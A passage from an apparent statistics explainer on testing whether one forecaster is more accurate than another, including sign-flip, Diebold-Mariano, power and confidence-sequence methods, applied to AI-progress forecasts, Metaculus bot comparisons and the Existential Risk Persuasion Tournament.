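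The p-value of a sign-flip test also has a floor. The real combination of signs always counts, and so does its mirror image with every sign reversed, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below

2 / 2ⁿ

With five questions, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach 0.05 even if A wins every question by 50 points. The minimum falls to 0.031 with six questions and 0.008 with eight. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test have the same minimums.

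The t-test has no minimum p-value. On the first five benchmarks alone, A and B's absolute errors give t = −6.5 and a p-value of about 0.003. A was closer on all five, but the permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 for the same data. The t-test's p-value is lower only because the test assumes that the differences in error are normally distributed, which nobody can check with five numbers.

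Döhrn works through a five-year example. One forecaster's absolute errors are 0.4, 3, 2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other's are 0.8, 3.9, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.3. The first has the lower average, 1.18 against 1.50, and was closer in four of the five years. Of the 32 ways to assign each year's two errors to the forecasters, three (9.4%) give the first forecaster a lead at least this large, including the actual assignment. Counting leads of at least that size for the second forecaster as well makes it six, or 19%.

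### A bootstrap interval

The bootstrap gives a range for the average difference instead of a p-value. The scorer draws eight questions at random, with replacement, from the eight available, so some questions can appear several times and others not at all. The scorer repeats this thousands of times and calculates the average difference for each draw. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. For A and B's absolute errors, it runs from about −5 to +4 points. Zero is well inside the interval, so the record is compatible with either forecaster being better.

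The result again depends on benchmark 8. About 34% of the random samples leave it out, 39% include it once and 26% include it more than once. A is ahead in almost every sample that includes it at most once, and B is ahead in almost all the others.

The method assumes that the questions are independent and that these eight resemble the wider set they came from. With so few questions, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. The t-test interval is wider, from −7.9 to +4.9.

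### Why the p-values disagree

| Test | Null hypothesis | Share of the total weight on benchmark 8 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Each forecaster is equally likely to be closer | 1 of 8 wins (13%) | 0.07 |
| Wilcoxon | Differences are symmetric about zero | 8 of 36 rank points (22%) | 0.18 |
| Paired t, absolute errors | The average difference is zero | 17 of 46 points (37%) | 0.60 |
| Sign-flip, absolute errors | Differences are symmetric about zero | 17 of 46 points (37%) | 0.70 |
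| Sign-flip, squared errors | Differences are symmetric about zero | 731 of 1,182 squared points (62%) | 1.00 |

The more weight a test puts on benchmark 8, the higher its p-value. Without that benchmark, A would have won all seven questions, and the sign test, the Wilcoxon test and both sign-flip tests would all have given a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. The tests therefore differ only in how much one bad miss offsets those seven wins.

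None of the p-values in the table reaches 0.05, but the choice of test still matters. A scorer who favored A could report 0.07 and call it suggestive, while one who favored B could report 1.00. As with the error measure, scorers can avoid the suspicion that they picked the test to suit a favorite by choosing it beforehand. For a record judged by MAE, the matching test is a t-test or sign-flip test on absolute errors. The sign test is still worth reporting, as long as readers understand that it tests which forecaster is usually closer, not which has the smaller average error.

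### Evidence on which test works best

Döhrn ran several of these tests on real forecasters. The first set was eight organisations that predicted the next year's US economic growth each December, with outcomes from 2008 to 2018. Eaton Corporation, a manufacturer, had the lowest average error, 0.45 percentage points, and the others ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. Using a corrected version of the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard tool in economics, Döhrn found no statistically significant difference at the 5% level in any of the 28 possible pairs.

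The permutation test on absolute errors was more sensitive. At the 10% level, it put Eaton ahead of four rivals and the National Association of Home Builders ahead of one. For Eaton against the Conference Board, a business research group, the two-sided p-value was about 0.03, compared with 0.14 from the Diebold-Mariano test. That was the only pair below 5%, but with 28 pairs, one or two would be expected to fall below that level by chance.

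The second set has eight outcomes, the same number as A and B's record. It covers five institutions' forecasts of German growth, made every spring from 2011 to 2018. Permutation tests on both absolute and squared errors found the International Monetary Fund (IMF) less accurate than the European Commission and the German government, with p-values just under 0.05. The Diebold-Mariano test gave p-values of 0.12 and 0.10. Eight outcomes can therefore be enough for a significant result when one forecaster is fairly consistently worse. But the IMF's forecasts were more than three weeks older on average, so timing as well as skill may explain the difference in accuracy. Döhrn thinks the gap in timing is too small to matter much.

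Real data can't show which test is right, because nobody knows which forecaster is better. Döhrn therefore simulated errors for two forecasters over 8, 10, 12 or 14 outcomes and made one forecaster worse by a fixed amount. In every setting the permutation test on absolute errors had the most power, followed by the permutation test on squared errors and then the Diebold-Mariano test. With eight outcomes and errors whose standard deviation was 1, the absolute-error test needed a gap of 1.2 to detect the difference 95% of the time, the squared-error test needed 1.3, and Diebold-Mariano needed 1.4. With 14 outcomes the required gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1.

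The extra power didn't come from false positives. When the two forecasters were equally good, the absolute-error permutation test gave a significant result in 3.7% to 7.0% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. The Diebold-Mariano test did so in 3.9% to 9.3%.

This is a good argument for the permutation test on absolute errors, but the simulated errors came from a normal distribution, where misses like A's 30 points are very rare. The two forecasters' simulated errors were also unrelated. Real forecasters tend to miss the same outcomes, so Döhrn expects all the tests to be more powerful in practice.

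### The Diebold-Mariano test

The tests so far assume that the questions are independent, but in economic forecasting they often aren't. Suppose that every quarter, two forecasters predict growth one year ahead. An unexpected recession will spoil about four forecasts in a row, and if it hurts one forecaster more than the other, the loss differences for those quarters will all favor the same forecaster. A t-test would count each of them as a separate piece of evidence.

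Diebold and Mariano designed their test for this situation. As they wrote in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), it works with many error measures, and the errors may be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasters. The statistic is the average difference divided by a standard error that allows for the correlation:

DM = d̄ / √(ω̂²/T)

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁)

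T is the number of forecasts, and h is how many periods ahead each one is made. The first term, γ̂₀, is the ordinary variance of the differences. Each later term γ̂ⱼ measures how strongly a difference is related to the one j periods earlier. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of good forecasts made h periods ahead should be unrelated when they are h or more periods apart. For quarterly forecasts one year ahead, h is 4.

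Diebold calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple. It doesn't require knowing how the forecasts were made, so it suits expert judgement as well as statistical models. It assumes only that the loss differences are *covariance stationary*, meaning that their average and variance stay the same throughout the record and the covariance between two differences depends only on how far apart in time they are.

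In large samples, a scorer can compare DM with the normal distribution and call a value beyond ±1.96 significant at the 5% level. For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's 1997 correction shrinks the statistic:

MDM = DM × √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

It also replaces the normal distribution with the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With eight forecasts, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.36, and the correction shrinks the statistic by 6% for forecasts one period ahead, 19% for two and 69% for six.

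**One-step forecasts.** When h is 1, the corrected test is identical to the paired t-test. The variance ω̂² then has only its first term, which is the sum of squared deviations from the average difference divided by T. The t-test divides the same sum by T − 1, so s² = γ̂₀ × T/(T − 1). The correction factor for h = 1 is √[(T − 1)/T], which exactly makes up for this:

MDM = √(T − 1) × d̄/√γ̂₀ = d̄ / (s/√T) = t

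For A and B, the uncorrected Diebold-Mariano statistic is −0.59, with a p-value of 0.56 under the normal distribution. The corrected statistic is −0.55, with a p-value of 0.60, the same as in the t-test. The corrected test and the t-test are equivalent for one-step forecasts, so reporting both adds no information.

The estimate ω̂² can be negative when the later terms are negative and large, even though a true variance can't be. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens far more often than people had thought. They simulated two equally accurate forecasters with no real correlation over time. With eight forecasts, the estimate was below zero in 7% of simulations for forecasts made two periods ahead, 17% for three periods and 42% for six. With 64 forecasts, the problem almost disappeared.

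The test statistic can't be computed from a negative variance estimate, because it requires the estimate's square root. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result automatically significant. This works badly in small samples. Harvey and colleagues found that with eight forecasts made six periods ahead, a test meant to have a 10% false-alarm rate had a 47% rate. Treating a negative estimate as "no significant difference" lowered the rate considerably, though it still reached about 16% in some settings.

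Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, improve the usual test for small samples. The usual test treats the estimated variance as if it were the true one, but in a short record the estimate may be far off. Their version uses variance estimates that can't be negative and thresholds that allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. With 40 forecasts, their two recommended versions require a statistic of about 2.4 instead of 1.96. With eight, the same rules would require about 2.7 or 2.8.

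Coroneo and Iacone applied their versions of the Diebold-Mariano test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of US economists, comparing the panel's forecasts with a rule that always predicts no change. For the current quarter's unemployment rate between 2007 and 2016, the usual Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.83, which would normally be clear evidence of skill. However, the usual formula for current-quarter forecasts ignores correlation between successive loss differences, which was 0.67 here. Their versions gave 1.81 and 1.57, neither significant even at the 10% level. Across the survey as a whole, they conclude that part of the panel's apparent advantage was spurious.

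Harvey and colleagues recommend this method for forecasts more than one period ahead. For forecasts one period ahead, they prefer the older correction, which in that case is the same as the t-test, because the newer method has less power. In one simulation with eight forecasts, one forecaster's errors had 12 times the variance of the other's. The t-test detected the difference 71% of the time at the 10% level, while the two newer versions they tried detected it 56% and 36% of the time.

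Alternatively, Diebold and Lopez suggest splitting overlapping forecasts into series that don't overlap and testing each one at a stricter level. Quarterly forecasts one year ahead would form four series, each tested at the 0.05/4 = 0.0125 level. By the 2/2ⁿ rule, a sign test needs at least eight forecasts in a series to produce a p-value that low. If the series are equally long, that takes 32 forecasts, or eight years of data.

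### AI questions are not a time series

Growth and inflation figures come out every quarter in a fixed order, but AI questions usually don't resolve that way. A survey may include eight benchmark questions that all resolve on 31 December, one about a lawsuit that could end at any time, and one about 2030. No fixed period separates one question from the next, so h has no natural value and "the previous question" has no clear meaning.

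Ignoring this can make the result depend on an arbitrary order. A and B's eight benchmarks came due together, and their numbering is arbitrary. Suppose a scorer nevertheless assumes that each difference may be related to the two before it and sets h to 3. In the order listed, the variance estimate for absolute errors is 46.2 and the corrected test gives a p-value of 0.68. If the scorer lists the same benchmarks in the order 6, 1, 4, 8, 7, 2, 3, 5, the estimate becomes −6.8. Diebold and Mariano suggest treating a negative variance as zero, in which case A would count as significantly better, although no forecast or outcome has changed. Reordering the benchmarks doesn't change the results of the sign, Wilcoxon, t and sign-flip tests, so they are safer for AI questions.

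Covariance stationarity is also doubtful. A question due next month and one due in five years will have loss differences of very different sizes, so their variance isn't constant. The average difference may change too. A might have done better than B while AI progress followed its older trend and worse after progress sped up in 2024. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) notes that the Diebold-Mariano test can't detect such differences if they cancel out over the whole record. The paper's own test uses averages over short stretches of time. Applied to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, it showed that the panel typically beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions. But the test needs a long, regular series, which few AI forecasters have.

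Even the tests that ignore the order need independent questions, but AI capabilities tend to rise together. One strong new model can raise the best scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks on the same day.

Economic forecasts for many countries are a closer parallel. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) compares growth forecasts by the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A shock such as the global financial crisis affects many countries at once, and the loss differences between the two institutions were strongly related across countries. The paper's tests allow for common shocks and correlation over time, and they showed little difference between the IMF and the OECD. AI benchmarks are also subject to common shocks, but the tests use a series of results for each country, and benchmarks often saturate too soon to provide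 one.

With a short AI record, a scorer can adapt the sign-flip test by sorting the questions into related groups and flipping all the signs in a group together. Suppose A and B's benchmarks come in four pairs, with 1 and 2 on coding, 3 and 4 on mathematics, and so on. The differences in absolute error within each pair add up to −10, −8, −5 and +11, for a total of −12. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, ten give a total at least as far from zero as −12, so the p-value is 0.63.

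Grouping barely changes the conclusion about A and B, whose difference was far from significant anyway, but it raises the lowest possible p-value. With four independent groups, that minimum is 2/16, or 0.125, so even a forecaster who won all eight questions couldn't reach 0.05. If all eight depended on a single bet about the pace of AI progress, there would be one group and two combinations, and the p-value would be 1 whatever the results.

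## How many resolved questions are enough

None of the tests on A and B's eight benchmarks reached the 5% level, but a test on so few questions will usually miss a real difference. If A really is better, and the average difference in loss is half the standard deviation of the differences across questions, a t-test on eight questions would detect it only about 23% of the time.

### The rule of thumb

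Scorers can estimate in advance how many questions they need. Let δ be the true average loss difference divided by the standard deviation of the loss differences. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√n standard deviations, so the true average difference is δ√n standard errors from zero.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed average is more than 1.960 standard errors from zero. Luck will put the observed average above or below the true gap. For it to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.842 standard errors beyond it, because a normally distributed quantity is above that point in 80% of cases. So

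δ√n = 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802

n = 2.802²/δ² ≈ 7.85/δ²

A gap of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 31 questions, and a gap of 0.2 requires about 196. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions required. The formula assumes the standard deviation is known. Estimating it from the data, as a t-test does, adds about three questions in both cases.

The formula depends on δ, which nobody knows. On A and B's absolute errors, the average difference is 1.5 points and the standard deviation is 7.69, so the estimated δ is 0.195 and the formula gives 206 questions. On the first seven benchmarks alone, the estimated δ is 2.1 and the formula gives two questions. The formula isn't accurate for numbers that small, but a handful would be enough. Including one more benchmark raises the answer from a handful of questions to more than 200. It is safer to choose the smallest gap that would matter and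 plan for that.

Low power also distorts significant results. With eight questions, a t-test reaches the 5% level only when the observed gap is at least 0.84 standard deviations. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in favour of the better forecaster overstates the gap by at least two thirds.

A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, who writes the newsletter Telling the Future, says it takes "on the order of 100 unique questions" to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project needed nine months to build track records of that length. By the formula, 100 questions give 80% power to detect a δ of 0.28. Recent comparisons are about this size. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI forecasting bots also answered.

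### Perfect and noisy forecasters

For yes-or-no questions, δ follows from how far off a forecaster's probabilities are. Suppose A always states the true probability p and B is always off by e. B's Brier score is worse by e² on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is 2e√[p(1 − p)]. Dividing one by the other gives

δ = e / (2√[p(1 − p)])

When p is 50%, δ equals e. If B is off by 10 percentage points on every such question, δ is 0.1 and the scorer needs 785 questions. If B is off by 20 points, the scorer needs 196. For the same 10-point error, the scorer needs fewer questions when the events are unlikely. If the true probability is 10% and B says 20%, 283 questions are enough.

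Bosse's simulation gives similar numbers under less tidy conditions. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities, and four others reported them with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. He added the noise on the log-odds scale because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%. He scored everyone with the log score, compared each noisy forecaster with the perfect one in a paired t-test, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

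The forecaster with a noise level of 0.5 was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, but still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question contests. The noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8%.

These win rates are enough to work out δ. An 8% chance of winning means that the true gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and dividing by √50 gives a δ of 0.2. For the less noisy forecaster, the same calculation gives 0.1. The t-test would then detect the gap this often:

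| Independent questions | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 (noise level 1) | 28% | 51% | 80% | 99% | over 99% |
| δ = 0.1 (noise level 0.5) | 11% | 17% | 29% | 61% | 88% |

Bosse's own result for 100 questions and a "fairly large" difference was under 50%. Because δ is roughly proportional to the noise, the forecaster with a noise level of 0.1 would need nearly 20,000 questions.

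A reader of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* showed the same pattern without a simulation. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 45% while the other says 55%. The worse forecaster scores better whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

The formula also supports Bosse's reply to the reader who doubted that a gap too small to detect in 100 questions matters. δ measures the size of the gap relative to the noise in the outcomes, not how much the gap matters. On evenly balanced questions, a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% would usually go undetected for hundreds of questions, no matter how much depended on the forecasts.

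But a decision-maker who has to follow someone doesn't need a significant result. In Bosse's 50-question contests, picking the winner would have picked the perfect forecaster 76% of the time against one rival and 92% against the other. When neither forecaster costs more, that is a good reason to follow the leader, but not to announce that the leader is more skilled.

A third reader thought Bosse's gaps were unrealistically small. The top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05 in average score, which the reader took to be as large as the effect of the highest noise level. Those observed differences include luck, though. In Bosse's simulation, the noisiest forecaster's average log score was 0.08 worse than the perfect forecaster's. With a δ of 0.2, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.4, so the standard error over 50 questions is nearly 0.06, and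 equally good forecasters could easily finish 0.05 apart.

Scorers who can't wait for 100 questions to resolve can look for other signs of skill. Telling the Future describes a test that Mark Himmelstein and others developed at the Forecasting Research Institute. Scores on cognitive tasks, such as continuing a pattern or updating a probability, explain about 40% of the variation in people's forecasting performance elsewhere. Adding some real forecasting questions raises this to more than 60%. But the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so it would be little help in comparing two good ones.

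Another shortcut is to score people immediately by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. The newsletter reports that this works almost as well as waiting for outcomes. The method seems risky for AI, where the crowd has often underestimated progress. Someone who correctly expected faster progress would have scored poorly.

### Related questions count for less

All these numbers assume independent questions. If the loss differences on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The *effective number of questions* is therefore

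n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 carry as much information as 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones. At the same correlation, A and B's eight benchmarks would count as 2.6.

Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand questions count as only 3.3 independent ones. Reaching the 31 effective questions that a gap of 0.5 requires takes about 80 questions at a correlation of 0.02 and about 430 at 0.03, and is impossible above roughly 0.032.

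Adding questions on new subjects helps much more than adding questions on the same subject. A hundred questions that are all correlated at 0.3 have an effective number of 3.3. If they instead come in ten unrelated groups of ten, with the same correlation inside each group, the effective number is 27. A scorer comparing AI forecasters would learn more from a few questions each about benchmarks, chip exports, revenue, regulation and employment than from dozens of questions about coding benchmarks.

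Only the correlation between loss differences matters, and it can be low even when the outcomes move together. If a new model raises every benchmark score and A and B had made nearly the same forecasts, their errors change by about the same amount, and the change cancels when the scorer subtracts one error from the other. If A had expected faster progress than B on every benchmark, the higher scores shift every loss difference in A's favour. The loss differences are therefore most correlated when a scorer compares someone who expects rapid AI progress with someone who doubts it, which is the comparison people usually want.

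Ignoring the correlation produces false positives. Suppose A and B are equally good in the long run, and their loss differences on ten questions are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. A t-test that treats the questions as independent will give a significant result about 35% of the time instead of 5%. A surprise that affects all ten questions pushes the differences the same way, which moves their average away from zero but leaves the spread around it small. Because the test uses that spread to estimate how much the average could vary by chance, it underestimates the role of chance.

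For the same reason, the scorer can't estimate r from the record alone if all the questions depend on one cause. Ten differences that all favour A because of one lucky bet look the same as ten that favour A because of skill, so the scorer has to use outside knowledge to judge how closely the questions are related.

In Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, the site proposed a simple way to make this judgement. It had been comparing bots with professional forecasters on questions about many subjects, some of them nearly duplicates. For a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, it gives each question a weight of

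log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so the group counts as 1.5 questions. A group of six counts as 2.4 questions, and a group of 64 counts as about six. When Metaculus repeats a question, the second version gets a weight of ½ and the third ⅓. The scorer then runs a t-test in which the sum of the weights replaces the number of questions. If A and B's benchmarks come in four related pairs, their eight results count as 4.2 questions.

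As a group of questions grows, Metaculus's total weight keeps rising slowly, while the effective number from the correlation formula levels off at 1/r. Metaculus gives a group of six the weight that the correlation formula would give it at r = 0.3, but it gives a group of 64 the weight for r of about 0.16. The correlation formula seems more suitable for benchmarks that all respond to the same new model. Metaculus admits that its weights are subjective and don't capture the full pattern of correlation, but argues that they are better than the usual practice of counting every question as one. It planned to set them when each question opens, which prevents a scorer from choosing weights that favour someone.

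Weights can matter even in fairly long records. One Metaculus bot had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. It rose from 13th to 6th when those three counted as 1.5 questions and the other related questions also lost weight. By late September 2024, a bot that had answered every question shared 47 weighted questions with the professionals. Eight bots were significantly worse than the professionals' median forecast and none was significantly better, before correcting for the number of bots.

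### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, since it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

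The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile of participants to the 57th. This difference wasn't statistically significant. The educated members of the public were at about the 3rd percentile.

Experts and superforecasters may still have differed in accuracy. A test on 38 independent questions has 80% power only if the average difference in loss is at least 0.45 standard deviations. If the questions had an average correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as eight independent questions, and the difference would have to be about twice as large for the same power. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help much, since everyone forecast the same 38 outcomes.

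The near-tie also hides opposite results in different subjects. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the progress that occurred. Climate experts also expected more progress than superforecasters, but there was less than either group's median forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and in 2022 this happened to be right for AI. The tournament would have favoured experts if it had asked only about AI, and superforecasters if it had asked only about climate technology.

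Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, where a rule that predicts no surprises is hard to beat. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to pay for expert forecasts, and it is a good reason to include both rules in any comparison.

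Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as when one participant is too cautious and another too confident. It can't remove an error that most participants share, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

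### Four AI results or one

The institute published the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concern the language-model tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
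|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one outcome favours the experts' forecasts. If the four outcomes were independent, a scorer could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to one. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts' forecasts a weight of more than 98%.

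Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the experts thought all four outcomes together had a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Neither group probably believed this. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would win gold at the Olympiad three years later would surely have also raised their forecast for MATH.

At the other extreme, all four outcomes might depend on whether language models improved quickly. Suppose that an Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold, which experts put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%, and the evidence would favor the experts by 3.7 to one. A single result favors them by between about 2 and 4 to one, depending on which outcome best represents the shared cause.

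The true figure is probably between these two, but closer to the lower one. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions, four questions provide about as much evidence as 2.1 independent ones. Raising the typical ratio of 2.8 to the power of 2.1 gives roughly nine to one. This is an approximation, because an exact answer requires the probability that each group gave to all four outcomes together. Future tournaments could ask forecasters for that joint probability directly, or ask how their forecast for one benchmark would change if the score on another turned out to be high.

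These are group figures, so they don't show that any particular expert beat any particular superforecaster. Some superforecasters may have given higher probabilities than most experts. A group's figures on the four questions may also come from different members, and their product would then not represent any one member's beliefs.

### Testing again after every resolution

Forecasting questions resolve one at a time, and a scorer who runs a new test after each one increases the chance of a false alarm. With two equally good forecasters, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14% with tests at five equally spaced points, 19% with ten, and 37% with a hundred. It grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments, because each test reuses most of the data from the one before, but with no limit on the number of tests,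 a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

If A and B's benchmarks had resolved in the order listed, the sign test would have given a p-value of 0.06 after five questions and 0.03 after six. A scorer waiting for significance could have stopped there and declared A the better forecaster. After the eighth question, the p-value would have risen to 0.07.

Published results can cross the line too. In four quarterly tournaments, Metaculus compared its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists the bots' average scores relative to the professionals:

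| Quarter | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |

The difference between the professionals and the bots was significant in the third quarter of 2024 but not in the fourth, although it changed by only 2.4 points, far less than the width of either interval. A small change in the difference can therefore determine whether a result is significant. Metaculus's four results come from separate sets of questions with different bots, so they aren't repeated tests of one record.

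A *confidence sequence* lets a scorer test as often as desired. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every question, with a 95% chance that all of them, however long the record grows, contain the true average difference up to that point. The scorer can therefore stop whenever the interval excludes zero, or continue and test again later.

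The method treats the comparison as a gambling game in which someone starts with $1 and bets before each question that A will be closer. If A and B are equally likely to be closer, the game is fair and the gambler's money isn't expected to grow. The chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level against the assumption that A and B are equally likely to be closer, no matter when it happens.

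Suppose the gambler always bets half the money on A, so each win multiplies it by 1.5 and each loss halves it. After A's six wins the gambler has $11.39, which is too little to confirm the sign test's early "significant" result. After seven wins the gambler has $17.09, and the loss on the eighth benchmark cuts that to $8.54. A scorer who didn't decide beforehand which forecaster to back would need a second gambler betting on B and would require either gambler to reach $40.

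In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) apply this idea to average differences in scores. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no events whose probabilities changed abruptly and tracked an ordinary 95% interval as the outcomes came in. The chance that it had been wrong at least once rose well above 5% and was still rising at the end. Their own intervals were never wrong in the simulation.

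The price is wider intervals. One of the simplest versions, for normally distributed differences with a known standard deviation, extends this many standard deviations on either side of the observed average:

√{(n + ρ) ln[(n + ρ)/(α²ρ)]} / n

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and the scorer sets ρ in advance to make the interval narrowest around a chosen sample size. With ρ at 11, which suits a record of about 100 questions, the interval is 1.9 times as wide as an ordinary one after ten questions and 1.5 times as wide after 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 standard deviations, a scorer would need up to 60 questions instead of 31. The number is somewhat lower in practice because the scorer can stop as soon as the interval excludes zero.

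Choe and Ramdas's main example shows how much data it takes to detect a small difference in accuracy. They compared the probabilities that FiveThirtyEight, a statistical news site, gave for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019 with probabilities from betting odds. After all the games, the 95% interval for the difference in Brier score ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027 in favour of the betting odds. The lead became clear after roughly 10,000 games. No AI timeline forecaster will have a record that long, but few comparisons between them involve a gap this small.

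Unlike the Diebold-Mariano test, the method doesn't assume that the average difference stays the same, so it suits AI forecasts. But a lead that was real when the scorer stopped can later disappear. In a comparison of methods for correcting rain forecasts in Brussels, one method was clearly ahead in 2012, lost its lead late that year, and didn't regain it until 2016.

Choe and Ramdas's main results require a limit on how much the two scores can differ on one question. The Brier score has such a limit, but the log score doesn't. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), which extends the approach to more than two forecasters, explains that the limit may depend on the forecasts themselves, as it does with the CRPS. It also depends on the forecasts with absolute errors. If A predicts 2030 and B predicts 2040, their errors can't differ by more than ten years, whenever the event happens.

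AI forecasters often answer all the questions in a survey on the same day, which creates a harder problem. The basic method assumes that forecasters see the result of one question before they forecast the next, as they would with daily weather. When forecasts are made further in advance, one surprise can make many of them inaccurate before anyone can react. Choe and Ramdas offer more conservative versions of the method for this case, but finding a powerful one "remains a challenging problem". Someone scoring a single AI survey would probably do better to choose one test date in advance and wait until then to run the test.

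Confidence sequences can't correct the bias in A and B's ten milestones, where the first events to happen favoured whoever had expected everything early. Metaculus gives an example of the same bias using 100 yes-or-no questions about whether events will happen within ten years, where each event has a 20% chance. After one year, about two events will have happened, and no question can resolve no until the ten years are over. At that point, a forecaster who said 50% for everything has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. By the end of the tenth year, their scores should be about 0.25 and 0.16. Metaculus's remedy is to leave each question out of the record until its scheduled date, even if the event has already happened.

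## Ranking many forecasters and picking out the best

AI surveys now attract hundreds of forecasters, and readers tend to look at whoever came first. Someone would come first even if all the forecasters were equally good, so the winner of a large survey needs stronger evidence of skill than A would need in a comparison with B alone.

### How far luck can carry the winner

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 ranked 413 people. If they were all equally skilled and a scorer tested each one against the average at the 5% level, about 21 would look significantly better or worse. The luckiest would typically finish about three standard errors above the mean, which would give a p-value of about 0.003 if the scorer had picked that person before seeing the results. There are 413 × 412/2 = 85,078 pairs of forecasters, and luck alone would produce a significant difference in about 4,250 of them.

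The first summary from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry on many questions. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The institute saw 32 as roughly what chance would give. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But each group appears in several comparisons and the questions are related, so the institute's reading is reasonable.

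### Correcting for the search

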